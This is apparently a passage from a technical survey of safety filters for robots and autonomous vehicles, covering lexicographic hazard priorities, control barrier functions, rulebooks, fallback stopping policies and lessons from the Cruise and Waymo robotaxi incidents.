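1. Cap every score for hazard 1 at its threshold, and keep the actions with the highest capped score.
2. Among the remaining actions, do the same for hazard 2, and continue down the list.
3. If several actions are left, pick the one that is best for the task, without a cap.

With the rear hazard first and thresholds of 0, the capped rear scores are −0.3 for braking and 0 for both holding speed and accelerating. The front score then breaks the tie in favor of holding speed. Without the cap, accelerating would be chosen in the first step because its rear score of +0.5 is higher than the +0.1 for holding speed, even though holding speed is already safe from the rear hazard.

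The cap has no effect if no action reaches the top-ranked hazard's threshold. When the obstacle was closer, the front critic rejected every action and scored braking highest. If the front hazard is ranked first, only braking survives the first step, whatever the rear scores are. A lower-ranked hazard can then affect the choice only if two actions tie for the highest score on the top-ranked hazard, which almost never happens with continuous scores. Discarding every action below the threshold would be even worse, because no action would remain.

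*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes an alternative that uses slack, an allowed distance from the best achievable score. A threshold might require a traveller to arrive within 30 minutes, while slack would allow any trip up to 20% slower than the fastest. The best action always qualifies, so the set of allowed actions is never empty. But slack can also allow a less safe action when a safe one is available. With a front slack of 0.7, holding speed would pass the first step along with braking and then be chosen for its better rear score, although braking is safe in front. A filter could avoid this by applying the slack only when no action reaches the threshold.

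### Why learning a priority order is hard

A lower-ranked critic's scores should reflect that the agent will keep avoiding the higher-ranked hazards. The urban-driving definition does this by making the second score the best result over only those policies that are acceptable under the first objective. On the road to the fork, with the tree ranked first, the car will have to go left into the flood. The flood score for $a$ therefore falls from +1 to −1, and the filter chooses the safe side road $b$.

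Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning is the learning method built on this definition. Tercan and Prabhu point out that it has no convergence guarantee, because the Bellman equation doesn't hold for these problems, and they discuss two kinds of task on which it fails.

In the first kind, the top objective accumulates as the agent acts. The algorithm compares the threshold only with what is still to come and ignores what the agent has already received. If a robot may absorb at most 10 units of radiation and has already absorbed 8, the algorithm would still accept a plan that adds 9, because 9 is below 10.

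In the second kind, the top objective is to reach a goal and the next is to take a cleaner route. Suppose the goal and the threshold are both 1 and $\gamma=0.9$. A two-move shortcut across a penalised tile gives the first move a score of 0.9, and a four-move detour around the tile gives it 0.73. Neither reaches the threshold, so the agent maximises the top score, takes the shortcut and ignores the penalty. Without discounting, the agent could put off the goal forever, as in the two-state example of So and colleagues. Tercan and Prabhu demonstrate the shortcut failure in a small maze. A critic for avoiding a hazard is less prone to this failure, but a critic for reaching a safe place to stop has the same form as the goal objective here.

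Their remedy adjusts the policy directly. It improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, using only adjustments that should not harm more important objectives. On one of their two maze tasks, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes, and on the other, 4 of 10 did. The older method fails on both tasks, but a designer could not rely on a method that often fails to find a good policy in a small maze.

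### Priority orders on robots

Selecting by priority is more reliable when the constraints come from a known model. In *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*, Lee, Kim and Ames (2023) had an A1 quadruped walk to a goal along a 20-second path near two circular danger zones, with radii of 1.7 and 1.34 metres. The first zone contained boxes too heavy for the robot to move. The second was artificial turf with one lighter box at its centre. The barrier conditions for the two zones can contradict each other in their formulation, so they kept the first strict and relaxed the second.

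Two controllers relax the second condition in different ways. One adds a slack variable to the condition and penalises its square. With this controller, the robot reached the goal but hit the box in the turf zone. The other computes how the robot would move if the turf zone were the only hazard, then penalises any departure from the resulting rate of change in the second margin. With this controller, the robot avoided the box and entered the turf zone less deeply. The comparison demonstrates the controllers on one course and gives no failure rates.

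In simulation, a larger weight on the second zone moved the robot further from its path, and if the weight was too large, the robot had trouble getting back. With three or more hazards, Lee and colleagues found that solving for all of them at once, with one weight per hazard, was too sensitive to the weights, because a poor choice can reduce a minor violation while worsening a major one. They therefore propose solving for the second hazard first, then holding its shortfall fixed while solving for the third.

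*Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Maithani, Arab and colleagues, 2025) ranks the parts of a person's body by safety priority, with the head above the hand. In tests, a real Franka arm consistently moved away from an approaching head, but a slowly approaching hand could touch the arm.

They also simulated an arm with three approaching obstacles, in ten trials at each of three difficulty levels. At the hardest level, the obstacles started 0.3 to 0.6 metres away and moved at up to 0.15 metres per second. With all constraints strict, some trials ended in violations, including contact with higher-priority obstacles. With the two lower-priority constraints relaxed, the arm never hit the top-priority obstacle, and every violation involved one of the other two.

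The tradeoff was that the arm passed closer to obstacles. Averaged over the ten trials, the recorded minimum distance fell from 14 to just under 10 centimetres at the hardest level, and from 25 to 19 at the easiest, where conflicts should have been rare. The form of the penalty probably explains part of this. The controller weighs a squared slack against departures from the task, so it can relax a lower-priority obstacle's constraint to stay on task as well as to satisfy the constraints of higher-priority obstacles.

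### Minimum-violation planning

A filter ranks single actions, and each critic may assume a different continuation. A planner can apply the same priorities to whole trajectories, so that every hazard is evaluated over the same future. This is called minimum-violation planning. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) presents an algorithm for tasks that are impossible without breaking some safety rule. The algorithm chooses which rules to break while keeping the level of unsafety as low as possible. On an autonomous golf cart, it overtook a stalled vehicle and returned to the correct lane. Without the rules, the best route would have been to cut through the oncoming lane. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats the same problem with ranked groups of rules, and uses driving rules about collisions, clearance and lanes as its example.

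Halder and colleagues apply it to a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. They rank avoiding a collision first, making progress second and staying in lane third. They score each violation as a whole number, with 0 meaning no violation.

| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Lane violation | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
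| Overtake, don't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Overtake furthest, don't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane, little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined penalty is 32 times the first grade, plus 4 times the progress grade, plus the lane grade. Since the lane grade never exceeds 3, even the worst lane violation adds less than one grade of progress does. The weighted progress and lane grades together always total less than 32, so they can't outweigh one step in the first grade. With whole-number grades, a weighted sum can therefore reproduce a priority order exactly, and an ordinary optimiser can solve the problem in one pass. With continuous scores, no set of weights does this in general, because lower-priority scores can always outweigh a small enough difference in a higher-priority one.

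### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues define a rulebook as a set of rules with a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. An outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, $y$ violates some higher-ranked rule more than $x$ does. If the ranking is complete, this is the lexicographic order.

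Rulebooks can't become infeasible, because when every outcome is terrible, the car takes the least terrible one. Designers must therefore decide in advance how to measure each violation. If a speed-limit rule gives 1 for any speeding, it gives the car no reason to slow down once some speeding is unavoidable. Counting the time spent above the limit preserves that reason.

In one example, a car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within its lane, or cross the lane boundary with proper clearance. The rulebook ranks being blocked as the worst violation but doesn't rank clearance against lane keeping, so squeezing past and crossing the boundary are both better than stopping, but neither is better than the other. The car crosses the boundary if a developer then ranks clearance higher, and squeezes past if the developer ranks lane keeping higher. For the car between the obstacle and the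 truck, a rulebook that left the two hazards unranked would reject accelerating but would not rank braking against holding speed, which is all the critics could establish. In the rulebook process, developers resolve such gaps before the planner runs.

Rules can also share a rank, and a developer may then combine them into a weighted sum. The scaling problem recurs within that sum, but only among hazards that someone has judged equally important.

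Their experiment on unavoidable collisions shows how much the ranking can matter. They gave a test car's planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at up to 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. If it stayed in lane and braked fully, it would still be moving at about 4 metres per second on impact.

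When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that were the car's own fault counted as worse than those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, at a higher speed. Whether legal fault should outweigh impact speed is a moral and political question that better critics wouldn't settle. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global rules, developed through public discussion, should set the priorities for safety and liability so that engineers don't have to. They estimate that complete traffic rules for Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups.

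### Should the order be fixed?

A fixed order is attractive mainly because people can check it. A regulator can read a list that ranks protecting the head above protecting the hand, and an investigator can see from a log which hazard decided the action. Weights of 500 and 250 are much harder to judge, because their effect depends on the units and the situation. A fixed order also limits the influence of learned preferences. Censi and colleagues suggest learning details such as the usual clearance from local driving data, and even deliberately misleading data could not override the safety rules, because they rank higher.

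The strongest argument against a lexicographic order is that a tiny improvement on the top-ranked hazard can outweigh a grave loss on a lower one. Halder and colleagues compare a trajectory with violations of 3.005 and 100 to another with violations of 3.006 and 2. The lexicographic order ranks the first trajectory higher, even though it reduces the first violation by only 0.001 and increases the second by 98. The same happens in the earlier case of an unavoidable front collision, where ranking the front hazard first makes the car swerve for a gain of 0.01 and have a second accident behind. With learned critics, a difference of 0.01 may be only error, in which case noise in the top critic determines the choice.

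A tolerance band treats two actions as tied on the top-priority constraint if their violation scores differ by less than a set amount, which should be at least as large as the critic's typical error. Applying the band pair by pair can produce a cycle. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, and actions A, B and C violate the top-priority constraint by 0.000, 0.008 and 0.016 and a lower-priority one by 3, 2 and 1. B beats A and C beats B, because each pair ties on the top-priority constraint and the winner has the smaller lower-priority violation. But A beats C, because their top-priority violations differ by 0.016. Measuring the tolerance from the smallest top-priority violation avoids the cycle and selects B. If A became unavailable, the same rule would select C over B, although neither had changed.

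Halder and colleagues instead use fixed intervals to grade each violation on its own, so no circle can arise. Speeding by 0.5 or 1 kilometre per hour could get the same grade, and speeding by 10 a worse one. Two nearly equal violations can still get different grades if they fall on either side of an interval's edge. In a test with eight ranked requirements and five intervals for each, the planner violated the second requirement more than it would have under a strict order. This allowed it to satisfy the third, which it could not do under the strict order. Halder and colleagues count the extra violation as an error and show that finer intervals reduce it. But a designer who finds the strict order too rigid may want that trade, and very fine intervals would make the order nearly strict again.

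Severity classes also let a designer rank combinations of hazard and severity. A designer who considers the front hazard more important could still rank every severe violation above every mild one, in the order severe front, severe rear, mild front, mild rear. If a shortfall above 0.25 counts as severe, braking causes a severe rear violation and holding speed causes only a mild front one, so the car holds speed even though the front hazard has priority. With the boundary at 0.35 both violations are mild, and at 0.15 both are severe, so the car brakes in either case. Choosing the boundaries is therefore as much a value judgement as choosing the ranking, and the designer has to justify a boundary for each hazard in that hazard's own units.

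A partial order over hazards leaves the hardest comparisons open, which is honest if nobody has the authority to make them. But the car still has to act within a fraction of a second. If two hazards are still unranked at run time, the action depends on how the code happens to break ties, such as by the order in which the programmer listed the actions. A tie-break that the designer has written down and tested, such as choosing the action with the lower expected impact energy, is easier to defend than an accidental one.

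## Stopping, fallback policies and recovery

A designer who doesn't want the filter to rank hazards can have it stop the machine whenever no action passes. But the machine can do harm while it is stopping and, depending on where it stops, afterwards. Stopping is therefore a policy that the critics can score like any other.

### Scoring a stop

A stop is safe if it meets two conditions:

1. No margin becomes negative before the machine comes to rest, whatever the hazard.
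2. No margin becomes negative afterwards, for as long as the machine has to stay there.

If the stopping policy $\pi$ brings the machine to rest at step $T$, its score for hazard $i$ is the smaller of two low points, one for each condition:

$$Q_i^\pi(s,a)=\min\{\,\min_{t<T}h_i(s_t),\ \min_{t\ge T}h_i(s_t)\,\}.$$

The training target for this critic is $\min\{h_i(s),\,Q_i^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\}$. The stopping policy, not a search, chooses the next action, so the inflated maximum described earlier doesn't arise. Because all the critics score the same policy, the minimum of their exact scores is the exact joint score when motion is deterministic and there is no discounting. An action then passes if the machine could still stop safely after taking it.

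Learned critics are likely to miss violations of the second condition, because these can come long after the stop and discounting gives them little weight. If another vehicle hits a stopped car after a minute, the collision is 1,200 steps away at 20 steps a second. With margins of +1 before the collision and −1 after it, the discounted score is negative only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.9994. It is safer to score the manoeuvre over a few seconds and check the resting place separately, as *SafeSpace* does with its certified end region.

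The critic's input also has to include whatever limits how long the machine can stay stopped, such as its battery charge. Otherwise the critic can't predict that a stopped machine will run out of power. According to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, about a dozen Waymo robotaxis got stuck in San Francisco after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. They stood still for so long that some ran out of battery, and tow trucks had to remove several.

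### Where stopping fails

Suppose a car and the truck behind it are both travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres apart. The truck driver reacts after one second and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so the truck covers 60 metres before it stops. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after 25 metres and the truck hits it. If the car brakes at 5, it stops 10 metres clear of the truck, but it needs 40 metres of clear road. If there is an obstacle 28 metres ahead, no braking rate avoids both collisions, because the car has to travel at least 30 metres to avoid the truck. "Stop" can therefore mean many policies, and the designer has to specify which one the critics score.

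An aircraft with a minimum speed can't stop, so the nearest equivalent is to fly in a circle. For the air taxis in the study by Choi and colleagues, the tightest full circle at 110 knots takes about a minute and is about 1.1 kilometres across. The second condition then applies to the whole circle and the required separation around it. The aircraft can keep circling only until its energy runs low.

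In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022), Curi, Lederer and colleagues tested a filter on one task where doing nothing is a good fallback and one where it isn't. In the first, a simulated running robot has to keep its average speed below a limit, and it stops if it does nothing. In the second, an aircraft's pitch angle starts 0.2 radians below its limit. Doing nothing doesn't keep the angle below the limit, so the filter needs a learned fallback policy. The filter was the only one of the four methods tested to avoid every violation in the pitch task.

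A humanoid robot may be unable to stay upright. In the simplest model of balance, a robot with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the ground and moving forwards at 0.5 metres per second can stop only if its foot presses down about 0.13 metres ahead of that centre. If its toes reach only 0.1 metres ahead, it has to take a step or fall. If it froze its joints after being pushed, the push would determine where it landed. As its fallback, the robot in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues instead directed its fall away from the protected region. For such a robot, the first condition applies to the space it falls through and the second to the place where it lies.

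### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, carried out a fallback manoeuvre with a pedestrian underneath it. The case is evidence only about fallback manoeuvres, because the car had no filter built from learned safety critics. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision detection subsystem determined whether the car would pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, based on factors such as the location and perceived severity of the impact.

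*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports Cruise commissioned from a law firm and the engineering consultancy Exponent. A human driver hit the pedestrian first, which put her in the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

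The car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because it had mistaken the collision for a side impact. In its summary of Exponent's findings, Cruise adds that a mapping error contributed, because the car's map data did not show that it was already in the outermost lane. Pulling over from that lane would have brought little or no benefit even if nobody had been under the car.

In terms of the two conditions, the car was already at rest and moved to find a better resting place, but the way there was unsafe. Critics might not have prevented this. The car had lost track of the pedestrian, and although its side camera showed her legs, the software didn't classify them. A margin measured to the nearest tracked pedestrian could therefore have stayed positive throughout. The manoeuvre ended when a check that didn't depend on recognising her detected that a wheel was slipping because of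 her body, and the car slowed to a halt. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise's remedy was a software update, and it told the regulator that the updated car would have remained stationary. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favorably as possible, and parts of the Exponent report are redacted. But Cruise itself admitted in the recall report that the car chose the wrong fallback.

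A robotaxi tries to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop and doesn't guarantee minimal risk. He recommends that after a collision, a car locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, before it moves, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. He also suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the decision to have the car move by itself.

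### When many cars stop at once

Robotaxis have since blocked traffic on a larger scale. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections with dark traffic lights. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But the cars sometimes requested human confirmation before crossing, and a surge of requests delayed the responses. The mayor told Waymo's chief executive that one car had blocked a fire truck on its way to a fire, in a text message quoted by Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

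On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes passengers who were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported a "system malfunction" and no injuries. 凤凰网's column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) claims that the cars stopped in place because they had lost contact with their cloud platform, and that several vehicles behind ran into them. If this unconfirmed account is right, the stops violated the second condition.

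A single car's critics could miss these problems for two reasons. Blocking a fire truck does not damage the car, so it is probably not on the list of hazards. And a stop that is harmless for one car may be harmful when a hundred cars stop at the same time for the same reason. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so crews might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult when the system treats each car as independent.

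### Choosing among fallback policies

Because any one fallback can fail, a filter may need several, such as braking in lane, pulling over and driving on to the next exit. It takes each policy's worst score across the hazards and keeps the policies that meet the thresholds. If the critics are right, all the remaining policies are safe, so the choice among them can depend on convenience. A learned model can make this choice, because a mistake would then waste time but not make the agent unsafe.

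Janwani, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *A learning-based framework for safe human-robot collaboration*, built an early system that switches in this way. A person drives a tracked robot around obstacles, and a barrier-function filter keeps the robot in states from which a backup controller can protect it. How much the filter restricts the driver depends on the backup controller, so a neural network estimates the driver's intention from recent data and keeps choosing the controller that suits it. The 2023 preprint of the same title reports that switching outperformed a single backup controller in some scenarios. Switching never stopped the driver from reaching the goal, whereas some of the single controllers did. The team left a formal way to compute which states are safely reachable under several controllers for later work.

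A longer forecast can't always make up for having only one fallback. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) demonstrates this with an inverted pendulum, for which the safe set under one backup controller stops growing beyond a certain forecast length. The paper enlarges the set by combining several controllers through a soft maximum, a smooth approximation to the largest score. A smooth function matters to a controller that uses the score's gradient, because the gradient of an ordinary maximum jumps when the best policy changes. For $m$ policies with worst scores $q_1,\dots,q_m$, a cautious version is

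$$\frac{1}{\rho}\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_k e^{\rho q_k}\Big)\ \le\ \max_k q_k.$$

It gives 0.24 for scores of 0.3 and 0.1 with $\rho=10$. A larger $\rho$ brings the result closer to 0.3 but makes the transition sharper.

A fallback can also consist of two controllers, one that drives the machine to a resting region and one that keeps it there. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that the combination still keeps the machine in the region if the second controller has full authority everywhere inside it. The handover outside the region can be abrupt or gradual. The two jobs match the two conditions for a safe stop, so a designer can develop and test each controller against its own condition.

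Blending the controls of two fallbacks is riskier than choosing between them. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, averaging their steering commands leads straight into it. A blend therefore needs its own score, separate from those of the two fallbacks.

### Recovery into the safe set

Random disturbances and model errors can push an agent out of the region where its fallback policy is certified to work. The filter by Curi and colleagues has a rule for this. They start with a learned model of the motion and a set of plausible alternatives within its error bounds, and they train a safe policy against the worst of these. With the sign reversed so that positive means safe, the score of a state is

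$$W(s)=\min_{f}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t h(s_t)\Big],$$

the expected discounted sum of future margins under the safe policy, in the least favourable plausible model $f$. If $W(s)$ is at or above a threshold $w$, the filter picks the action closest to the proposal that keeps the next state's expected score at or above $w$. If $W(s)$ is below $w$, the safe policy takes over until the score has recovered.

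Since $W$ is a sum, large margins later can offset a violation now. Suppose the best the aircraft can do is stay 0.2 radians below its pitch limit forever, which gives $W=0.2/(1-0.99)=20$ at $\gamma=0.99$. An aircraft that is 0.1 above the limit now and 0.2 below it from the next step on scores $-0.1+0.99\times 20=19.7$. Curi and colleagues prove that a threshold above $\gamma$ times the best possible score, here 19.8, excludes every violating state. But it also excludes an aircraft that stays 0.19 below the limit forever, which scores 19. In practice, they treat the threshold as a tuning parameter.

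During recovery, a summed score has one advantage over a score for the worst moment, because each further step in violation lowers the sum and the agent therefore scores higher by ending the violation sooner.

The safety proof covers agents that start inside the certified region and holds with high probability for a limited number of steps. It requires the expected score under the safe policy to keep rising towards the best possible value from every state that isn't yet in violation. An agent that has left the region without a violation should therefore tend to move back, but the proof gives no guarantee after a violation.

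Later work has kept the certified region but changed the switch. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), on control barrier functions for the VISTA F-16 jet, blends the pilot's or AI's command with the backup controller's. The backup gains influence as the aircraft approaches the boundary of its safe set and has full control there. FAITH uses a single filter network and has no switch. These filters are built around a single safety value. With several critics, the agent should recover to a state from which one shared fallback satisfies all of them. If it returned to each critic's own safe set in turn, escaping one danger could lead it into another.

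### Chattering

With a single threshold, as in the rule of Curi and colleagues, the filter may keep switching between the task policy and the fallback, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the threshold is 0, and the score falls by 0.03 per step under the task policy and rises by 0.02 per step under the fallback. Starting from 0, the score goes to −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, −0.02 and back to 0, and the filter switches policies four times in every five steps. A filter that runs 20 times a second would switch 16 times a second. This can wear out brakes and joints, and a machine that alternates between two manoeuvres may not complete either.

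The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for entering and leaving the fallback. If the filter still enters the fallback below 0 but leaves only at 0.2 or above, then with the same numbers it switches once in each direction over a cycle of about a second. The entry threshold has to stay at the safety threshold. Lowering it would also reduce switching, but would let through actions that a critic rejects. The gap between the thresholds should be larger than the step-to-step noise in the scores, or noise alone will cause switches.

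A minimum dwell time keeps the fallback in control for a set period, say one second, even if the score recovers sooner. The task policy should have no minimum dwell time, because the filter would be unable to respond to a new danger until that time ended.

Contradictory corrections can also come from two fallbacks with nearly equal scores. Suppose a car is two seconds from an obstacle and has to move 1.5 metres sideways, to the left or to the right. If it starts at once, it needs a sideways acceleration of 0.75 metres per second squared. If it alternates between left and right for a second, it needs 3, and after a second and a half it needs 12, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The filter should therefore commit to one manoeuvre. A simple rule is to change from policy $k$ to policy $j$ only if $k$ no longer passes or if

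$$\min_i Q_i^{\pi_j}\ \ge\ \min_i Q_i^{\pi_k}+\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is large enough to outweigh noise.

Some model-based filters are designed to commit to a plan they have already checked for safety. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three model-based filters, including model predictive shielding and gatekeeper. Model predictive shielding simulates one step of the task policy followed by the backup policy, and uses the backup whenever the simulated result is unsafe. The gatekeeper filter simulates more of the task policy before the backup and stores the whole plan if it is safe. If a later check fails, the agent continues with the stored plan, so one failed check doesn't cause an abrupt change.

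An agent needs to be able to abandon a fallback manoeuvre after committing to it. In the Cruise collision, the car stopped dragging the pedestrian only when wheel slip interrupted its pullover. With exact, undiscounted critics and deterministic motion, a manoeuvre's score can't fall while the agent carries it out, because the worst moment still to come can only stay the same or improve. If the score clearly falls, a critic was wrong or something has changed, and the filter should compare the other fallbacks again, including staying still.

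### Alerting a human and keeping records

The same fall in score is a good reason to alert a human, as is a collision, a state in which no fallback passes every critic, or a stop that has lasted longer than the resting place is known to be safe. The alert can't replace the fallback, because people respond too slowly. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the pullover was already under way. People can help more in deciding whether to leave a resting state, where waiting a few seconds usually does little harm.

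A designer also has to plan for many requests arriving at once. If ten operators need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 20 requests a minute, so when 200 cars ask together, the last one waits ten minutes. Each car therefore needs a fallback that stays acceptable even if no operator answers. The Wuhan column describes a draft Chinese standard that would require an automated car to use its own systems to handle a failed connection or failed remote assistance.

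If someone may have been hurt, Koopman recommends that remote staff call the emergency services immediately. After the Cruise collision, a bystander called them.

The log has to cover the fallback as well as the event that triggered it. Three minutes after the collision, the car sent Cruise's remote staff a 14-second video that didn't show it dragging the pedestrian. Cruise's incident team at first classified the case as a minor collision, and more than six hours passed before a message in its crisis channel clearly stated that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

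For a filter with several critics, an investigator would need every critic's scores and thresholds for the proposed action, the executed action and each available fallback, and the reason for every switch. Koopman also wants companies to preserve the vehicle's configuration and the communications with remote staff. The log should also include raw sensor data, because a list of the car's tracked objects would have left out the pedestrian.
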